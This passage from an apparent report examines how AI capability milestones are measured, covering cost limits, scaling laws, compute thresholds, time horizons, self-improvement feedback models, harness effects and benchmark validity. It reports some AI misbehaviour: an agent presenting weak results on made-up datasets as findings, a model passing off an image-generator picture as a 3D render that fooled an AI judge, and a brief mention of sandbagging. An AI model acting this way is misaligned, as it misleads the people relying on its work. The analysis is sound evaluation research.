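
*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a similar pattern in public projects. It examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so 61% is an upper limit on the share that went in unread.

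A company can also remove a bottleneck by dropping a check, which looks the same on a speed measure as automating the check. The gain is real if AI reviewers catch what human reviewers used to catch, but otherwise some bugs will surface later. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers had to undo, which is reassuring about sudden failures. However, they had no direct data on defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

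Other delays don't depend on anyone's working speed. If a research project includes a four-week training run on a fixed number of chips, it takes at least four weeks however quickly AI writes the code and reads the results. AI might shorten this delay by getting the same answer from a smaller run, but only if it is good at choosing experiments. The evidence so far shows that AI can take over some later stages of software work, but not that the remaining stages will speed up as much as coding did. A forecaster who applies a coding speed-up to all of research is assuming that they will.

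### What does a $300 limit do to a score?

Testers can also set a budget and count what a system achieves within it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were unresolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked the ones he considered especially significant and difficult. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

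Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, a score of 3%. One cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. Four other models resolved none.

Epoch then tried the same model again with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, the model resolved five conjectures for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. The benchmark run had resolved two for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 each. The three additional conjectures cost around $70,000 each, although part of that money went on resolving the first two again.

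The score depends on the cost limit. Of the five conjectures, two had a solution that cost less than $300, four had one under $500, and all five had one under $700. But these figures come from the best of several attempts. Two of the additional conjectures were resolved in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt at each with a $700 limit would probably resolve fewer than five. Spending more didn't always help. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, counting the benchmark run, and all failed.

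#### When the price decides the result

GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture during the benchmark run, but the result doesn't count because it went over the cost limit. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices yet, so the testing software calculated its costs at the rates of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and when Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated, the third solution came to $405.

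If OpenAI had set its prices 26% lower, the same solution would have cost $300 and the model would have scored 4% instead of 3%. If prices had been 22% higher, one of the two counted solutions would have gone over the limit and the score would have been 1%. The mathematics would have been the same in both cases. The mistake may also have affected how the model planned its work, because its budget tool still showed about $140 available when it had really spent $300.

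A fixed limit in dollars therefore gets easier to meet whenever prices fall. That is appropriate for a claim about what people can afford, because a cheaper solution is more useful, but it distorts a claim about mathematical ability. The budget also has to cover translating the argument into Lean, which can cost more than finding it. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model's proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written version could cite.

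The right budget depends on the claim being tested. A $300 limit suits a claim about what a mathematician could routinely buy. It would be a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a government or a large company could easily spend $220,000.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been resolved by October 29, 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch lists every solution, whether or not AI was involved, but counts only those from its official runs toward a model's score. The 17 make up 25% of the benchmark, but comparing that with the 3% from two months earlier doesn't measure AI progress. The 3% is one model's success rate with a single attempt and $300 per conjecture, while the 25% includes solutions by any person or model, with any budget and number of attempts.

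## Can a scaling exponent or growth rate serve as a milestone?

A test with Epoch's $300 limit measures what a model achieves at one level of spending. A scaling law covers many levels of computing power (compute), and the exponent b in the formula from the start, L = aC^(−b), is a single number for how quickly L falls as compute, C, increases.

Researchers often add a term for the errors that no amount of training can remove, since nobody can predict every word of a text:

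loss = E + a × C^(−b)

E is the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to multiply its compute by 2^(1/b).

| Exponent b | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Time if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 1,050,000 times as much | 10 years |
| 0.06 | About 104,000 times as much | 8.3 years |
| 0.10 | About 1,000 times as much | 5 years |

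A difference of 0.01 in the exponent changes the compute required by a factor of ten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

The exponent is also hard to estimate because it depends on the value the researcher assumes for E. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at some level of compute and 2.6 with a hundred times as much. If E is 0, the exponent is ln(3.0/2.6) ÷ ln(100), or 0.031. If E is 1.5, it is ln(1.5/1.1) ÷ ln(100), or 0.067. More measurements would narrow the range, but to estimate E well, a researcher needs models whose loss is close to E, which nobody has trained.

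Even a perfectly measured scaling exponent would make a poor milestone, because it measures how quickly loss falls as compute grows, not how good the models are now. Suppose one developer has an exponent of 0.05, and a rival has 0.06 but starts with 20% more reducible loss at the same compute. Despite its better exponent, the rival will have worse models until both developers have multiplied their compute by 1.2^100, or about 83 million.

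### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over all the text a model has to predict, and most of that text has little to do with whether the model can solve a given mathematics problem. Developers also change their models a great deal after pre-training, by teaching them to follow instructions and rewarding them for correct answers. This can raise test scores without adding to the pre-training compute used in the scaling law.

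Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, relate pre-training compute directly to test scores rather than to loss. They used results from about 5,000 existing model versions and 2,000 newly tested ones on six benchmarks. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed, and treated it as what a developer can attain with good post-training. This score follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 operations, it is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA.

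Models trained with the same compute can score very differently on different tests, and most developers' models score below the boundary. Before post-training, models with more compute quite often score below models with less. The gap that post-training closes also varies by test. Untuned models were already near the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on hard mathematics.

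The boundary was fairly stable on four of the six benchmarks, which is encouraging for forecasters. When Zhang and colleagues fitted it to one period's models and checked it against models from the next three months, the share at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But three months is a short test, and it covers open-weight models, which mostly trail the leading ones.

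Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the estimated boundary on hard MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. A rule that 13-billion-parameter models are too small to be good at mathematics would have been right at first but badly wrong by the end.

### What does a compute threshold catch?

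The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8.5 trillion tokens would need 6 × 200 billion × 8.5 trillion operations, or just over 10^25.

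This number suits regulators because a developer knows it before training starts and doesn't have to choose a benchmark, a harness or a human baseline to get it. The developer also can't lower it by having the model underperform on a test.

But the capability developers can get from 10^25 operations keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, from threefold for pre-training alone to tenfold for the whole training process.

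| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same capability three years later |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^22 |

The threshold misses more models every year if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger. If it is meant to single out the leading models, it eventually includes ordinary ones too, because compute budgets grow.

The first problem may be smaller than the table suggests. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that pre-training efficiency improved about 2.5 times a year for models at the largest scale but only 1.5 times for small ones. At 1.5 times a year, the compute a small developer needs for the same result would fall by a factor of only 3.4 in three years. Many of the best new methods seem to help only developers who already have a lot of compute.

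The AI Act's compute threshold also isn't final. A company can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite being above the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. Compute is an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than even a mediocre test.

### Extending a doubling time

Researchers can instead use a growth rate to estimate when AI will reach a milestone. METR's one-month milestone is a time horizon of 167 working hours at 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, which leaves log₂(167 ÷ 12), or about 3.8, doublings. METR published three doubling times in January, each based on a different part of the data.

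| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 338 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 498 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 745 days | February 2028 |

These dates only illustrate the arithmetic. They assume that the chosen trend continues unchanged and that 12 hours is the right starting point. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, and starting there would delay the three dates by about two, three and five months. METR also considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable, and the milestone is about ten times that, so nobody could confirm any of these dates with the current tasks.

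The slowest of the three rates is also based on results from two versions of the test. METR did not run its new tasks on GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old results with the new ones. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

A developer might use the doubling time itself as a milestone, promising extra safeguards once time horizons double in under 100 days. By METR's figures, that has already happened if we count from 2024, but not if we count from 2023.

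Growth rates calculated over short periods are no more reliable. Suppose one model has a horizon of 1 hour and another, a year later, has a horizon of 8 hours. The horizon has doubled three times, or once every 122 days. If each measurement could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, about as much as the choice of curve changed Opus 4.6's result, the doubling time could be anywhere from 88 to 199 days. An error that affects every model equally would cancel out, but errors from a few unusual tasks often don't.

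A system can also improve quickly from a very low starting point. If its time horizon rose from one second to one minute in a year, the horizon would have doubled about every 62 days, but the system could still do little useful work.

### When does improvement sustain itself?

Chojecki's self-improvement coefficient, κ, has no natural threshold. Two papers from September 2026 look for a threshold in the feedback from AI to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of training compute stay fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds the next improvements, but the remaining improvements may get harder to find.

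Their threshold is an elasticity of 1. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Here the input is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given capability, and the output is the amount of new efficiency that researchers add per month. The elasticity includes both the help from better AI and the growing difficulty of the work.

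If the elasticity is 0.8, the monthly improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, when efficiency doubles. Since that is less than double, the next doubling takes 15% longer. If the elasticity is 1.2, the monthly improvement rises by a factor of 2.3, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic allow for the same superexponential pattern in time horizons.

Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the elasticity to stay constant. They think temporary growth spurts are quite likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If the low-level code already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, for example, AI can at most double its speed. They also reject the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, because such a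 machine could still run into diminishing returns.

#### Is the feedback strong enough now?

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues split it into three factors:

loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If AI did all the research and total effort rose in step with efficiency, a return above 1 would be enough for progress to accelerate. The return is estimated at about 1, since efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

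The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their estimate, it rises by 6.5 points each time efficiency or compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (one unit on a natural log scale). The loop therefore reaches a strength of 1 if each index point makes research about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%, more productive.

To estimate the present value, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of that period and a fourfold one by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. That gives ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

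The verdict is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% makes it look:

| Assumed speed-up | Return to research | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 times | 1 | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.18 |

The second row uses the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In the third row, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate listed, while effort still triples. In that case, the loop would already be above the threshold.

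The third row is probably too high, because research effort seems to have recently grown much faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the fourfold speed-up very likely an overestimate, and engineering usually speeds up more than research as a whole. However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point is rising, which would raise the estimate.

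Even a loop strength above 1 would not prove that superintelligence is near. AI could rapidly get better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, such as well-defined optimisation, while its broader abilities improved no faster than before.

### Feedback below the critical value

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

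R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that effect that survives testing, integration and training, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

Suppose a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. Then R is 0.75. If the company gets better at testing and using what its AI produces, so that χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2. The company has crossed the threshold with the same AI model, so the threshold doesn't correspond to a particular level of capability.

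Growth rates don't show whether R is above 1 either. In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers or more compute speed up progress without changing R. A company can therefore grow fast with R below 1, or have R just above 1 and not visibly accelerate for some time.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. AGI and superintelligence are just points at 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 (today's capability) to 1 (the limit of the current research approach). The formula gives the highest value of R in each row.

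| Feedback strength a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, R never gets near 1, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback. In the third row, R starts at 0.75, briefly rises just above 1, and is back at about 0.75 by the time of AGI. Much of the acceleration in that row happens while R is below 1.

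Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match surveys of experts and picked the other values to show different patterns, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ. The years are therefore not evidence about the real world. The useful qualitative result is that an R below 1 would be a poor reason to expect slow progress.

A test of one company could also miss the threshold. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 alone and gain another 0.4 from the other's advances. Together they have an R of 1.1, so gains grow as they pass back and forth, even though neither company would reach the threshold alone.

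### The same scores can speed up and slow down

An advantage of loop strength over most growth milestones is that it doesn't depend on the units of capability. If Epoch doubled every gap on its index, a unit of efficiency would add 13 points instead of 6.5, but each point would be worth half as much to research, so the product of the two would stay the same, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

A claim that capability itself is accelerating lacks that protection. Suppose a system scores 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85 on a test in three successive years. We can express these scores as odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, or as log-odds, the natural logarithm of that ratio.

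| Scale | Three values | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Log-odds | 0, 0.85, 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Odds | 1, 2.33, 5.67 | 1.33 | 3.33 |

Progress slows on the first scale, speeds up slightly on the second and speeds up sharply on the third. All three put the years in the same order, and progress reaches a threshold of 0.85 in the third year on any of them. Changing the scale therefore doesn't affect when a milestone for a level is reached, but it may affect whether a milestone for acceleration is reached.

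#### Epoch's index and METR's hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses log-odds. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows this curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results together. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty show why an index is useful:

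| Capability on the index | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point improvement adds 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI would think progress had been more than twice as fast as someone who watched only the other benchmark would.

According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores on this index have risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR's horizons have grown exponentially over the same period. The two trends are compatible. When Epoch launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023.

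The choice of scale affects how large a step appears. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 (just under five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

### Does capability need a natural scale?

A critic can conclude that statements about the speed of AI progress are meaningless because capability has no natural unit. Epoch's straight line depends partly on its choice of an S-shaped curve, and another curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The available benchmarks could also make progress look faster, because many newer ones test the kind of reasoning that newer models specialise in.

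Epoch AI concedes part of this, calling absolute values and slopes meaningless by themselves and warning that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. But it maintains that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. The first claim is hard to test because impressiveness has no unit of measurement either.

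The second has better support, because two measures changed at about the same time. Epoch AI found that progress on the index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the horizon before looking for a change, so that steady exponential growth would not count as acceleration. The two measures could still share a bias if both added harder reasoning tasks at the wrong moment, so their agreement is some evidence of a real change, but they don't confirm it independently.

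Some comparisons don't depend on how the scale is drawn. Epoch AI puts o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 at 142.7 in December, 96 days later. Models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, so at that pace they would need about a year to cover the same distance. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change the number of points between the two models, but not the time each group takes to cover that distance. The uncertainty in the two scores is a bigger concern here than the scale.

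Another reply is to measure something that already has a unit. Burtsev defines research capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, so a drop from $100 to $25 counts the same as a drop from $20 to $5. Measures of algorithmic efficiency use compute in a similar way. These units make rates of change meaningful, but they measure only how much money or compute AI needs for certain work, not how capable it is in general.

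Developers whose safeguards depend on acceleration have to specify the unit in which they measure progress. If Anthropic measured its doubling of pace in METR's hours instead of index points, it would cross its speed threshold within months even on a steady trend, because the hours gained per month would double every 130 days.

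## When does a passed threshold fail to show general capability?

A developer can choose a sensible unit, measure carefully, and still draw the wrong conclusion from the result. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of what people infer from test scores and how they use them, not of the test itself. For example, passing a driving test may justify letting someone drive a car but not a bus.

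Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, proposed writing the inference out as an argument, so that critics can attack it step by step. For a claim about what an AI system can do in general, the steps are roughly these:

- Scoring: the system gets marks for succeeding and for nothing else.
- Sampling: the tasks represent the whole ability, so other tasks of the same kind would give a similar score.
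- Transfer: the system does about as well in other settings, with different tools or less help.
- Prediction: systems with higher scores are better at whatever the claim is about.

The argument holds only if all four steps do, so a reader who is 80% sure of each step, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 41% (0.8⁴) sure of the argument.

A test's scores can be accurate without showing general capability. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each answer is right or wrong, so the scoring is hard to fault. But because the competition bans calculators, its problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore wouldn't predict how well a language model handles large numbers, which are difficult for such models.

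### How often do benchmark designers make this argument?

For the same review, 29 experts read 445 papers, each presenting a language-model benchmark, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks without it |
|---|---|
| Any definition of the ability | 21.8% |
| A widely agreed definition | About 59% |
| Random or stratified sampling of tasks | 82.9% |
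| A statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures the ability | 46.6% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 68.8% |

The sampling figure is less bad than it looks, because over half of the designers chose at least some tasks by mapping out the ability and picking items to cover it, which is also a sound method. The 84% is harder to excuse, since an error bar takes almost no work to calculate. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

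A benchmark that lacks such an argument may still be valid, but its validity is unproven. The reviewers' judgments were also somewhat subjective. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish on their own websites and often cite when they announce a milestone.

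### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, shows how much a score can depend on the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores for two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
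| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets too long. Astra scored 34 points higher with those features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

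OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the older GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. It argues that testing with these two settings comes closest to how people use its models in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, because both products use the same settings.

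In ARC Prize's view, the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it, deciding for itself what to write down. The provider's harness shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

OpenAI has the better case if the claim is about what people can do with Astra. The 99.9% run is also the fairer comparison with the human testers in one respect, because they kept their memories from one move to the next. But ARC Prize is right about comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the 99.9% in a table beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and mentioned the harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8%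 came from the standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Much of the apparent gap between Astra and Opus 5 may therefore come from their harnesses.

Even if OpenAI is right about the harness, the 99.9% score doesn't measure general intelligence. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world. Changing the harness can't fix this, because the problem is which tasks the benchmark samples.

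### Can the system manage without instructions?

Test designers also decide how much of the work to do for the system. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), named after artificial superintelligence, varies this across four versions of each of its 60 research projects, which span 11 scientific fields. All four versions of a project have the same data, required outputs and scoring.

In one project, which has four versions, the agent has to model a physical system that changes over time in two dimensions. The first version is the most helpful and supplies the equation, the numerical formulation and the steps for solving it. The second describes only the type of equation and suitable methods. The third gives the agent the observations and the goal, and the fourth adds plausible but irrelevant material.

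| What the agent receives | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol (highest effort) | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 | 40.7 |
| Goal, data and irrelevant material | 27.0 | 50.4 | 42.4 |

If a milestone required a score of 70, both leading systems would pass with the full procedure and fall about 20 to 30 points short without it. Opus 5, whose figures come from a single run, is slightly ahead with the procedure and 11 points behind without it.

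About nine tenths of the average drop happens when the agents lose the step-by-step procedure. Losing the name of the method as well lowers their average score by only another 2.5 points. So the agents' main weakness here is turning a method into a complete piece of work, rather than choosing the method.

A human scientist would presumably also do worse without a procedure, so the drop doesn't by itself show a difference between AI and people. The harness also affects scores here, though less predictably than with Astra. Kimi K2.7 averaged 19.7 with its developer's harness and 27.3 with Anthropic's Claude Code, while the newer Kimi K3 scored about the same with both.

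Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not show the capability its name implies. Each project has a reference solution that someone produced before the agent started. A system that scored 100 would therefore have shown that it can redo research without being told how, which is far short of outperforming large groups of experts.

### From set tasks to paid work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, look like measures of nearly the same thing. In both, people compare an AI system's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of tasks on which the AI's work is at least as good. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two in February 2026:

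| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts from 44 occupations | 240 real projects by freelancers on the platform Upwork |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio and design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score | 74% | 4% |

AI comfortably passed the threshold of "as good as a professional at least half the time" on GDPval, but missed it by a factor of 12 on the Remote Labor Index. Neither set of tasks is a fair sample of office work. GDPval leans towards research and writing, which suits language models. The Remote Labor Index has more multimedia work because its designers needed tasks that judges could assess by looking or listening.

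Both benchmarks also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The system gets everything it needs in one message and never has to ask the client what he meant or deal with a change of plan. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as it improves on these tests, but they conclude that even very high scores wouldn't mean it could replace the professionals. People would spend less time doing the tasks and more time delegating and checking them.

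#### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen quickly from 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By 10 November the best score was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

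Part of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% comes from better test conditions. The first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission. The newer scores are probably closer to what AI can do, but the rise overstates how much the models themselves improved.

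GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed 20.8% of the projects in the November ranking. Anyone who had read the earlier score as evidence of general ability would have expected more. Readers could make a similar mistake with the 41.3% score, and Welingelichte Kringen warns that it doesn't mean 41% of all remote work. The test includes no client conversations or months-long assignments.

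The index also undermines time horizons as a milestone. A time horizon is meaningful on coding tasks because AI systems fail more often as the human working time increases. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the freelance projects. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music that a skilled person writes down quickly. A system with a 16-hour time horizon on software therefore has no meaningful time horizon on these projects.

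#### When the judge can't open the file

Scoring fails in a way of its own on these projects. Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted its strictness until it matched the human verdicts on four older models. It then tried the judge on two newer ones:

| Model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
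| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

If a milestone had required 15%, both newer models would have passed when graded by the AI judge but fallen far short when graded by people. In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D file contained a crude, misshapen room. To notice this, a judge has to open the file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of computer work AI agents are bad at.

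The judge accepted work from the newer models that was not yet good enough for a client. A judge checked against humans on last year's models may therefore fail on this year's, which are closest to the threshold.

#### Research that the original researchers rejected

A threshold is most useful if it predicts performance at real jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is only one organisation's standard, but the index was supposed to be among the best available summaries of general ability.

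Research on AI itself matters most for forecasts of superintelligence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and separate credit for computing. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

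The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets it had made up or picked by hand and presented the weak negative results as real findings. It asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. In both projects, it gave up on its most ambitious goal within ten hours.

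This fits what Zhou and colleagues found with a quite different method. In both cases, the agents could find a sensible direction and do the technical work, but struggled to turn that direction into a sound study.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the question, and no human team was tested with the same six-day limit. Lack of time doesn't explain much, though, because the agent stopped with hours left and over half of its model credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures recurred.

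AI has already met another common milestone, getting a paper it wrote through peer review. In 2025 a workshop at a leading conference accepted a paper written by an AI system, and the developer of another system reported that its paper, produced with some human help, was accepted to the main programme of the language-technology conference ACL. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

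### Why thresholds get worse once they matter

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. When nobody cares about a benchmark, a model scores well mainly by having the ability it tests, but once the score can influence customers or a share price, developers also have a reason to look for other ways to raise it.

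A benchmark score can overstate a model's general ability even when no one cheats. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model that are equally good at programming, but their scores on a certain benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 3 points because each happens to suit its questions slightly better or worse. If the company releases the version with the highest score, that score will on average be about 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points higher than a typical version's. Running the benchmark again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the chosen version is better at those particular questions.

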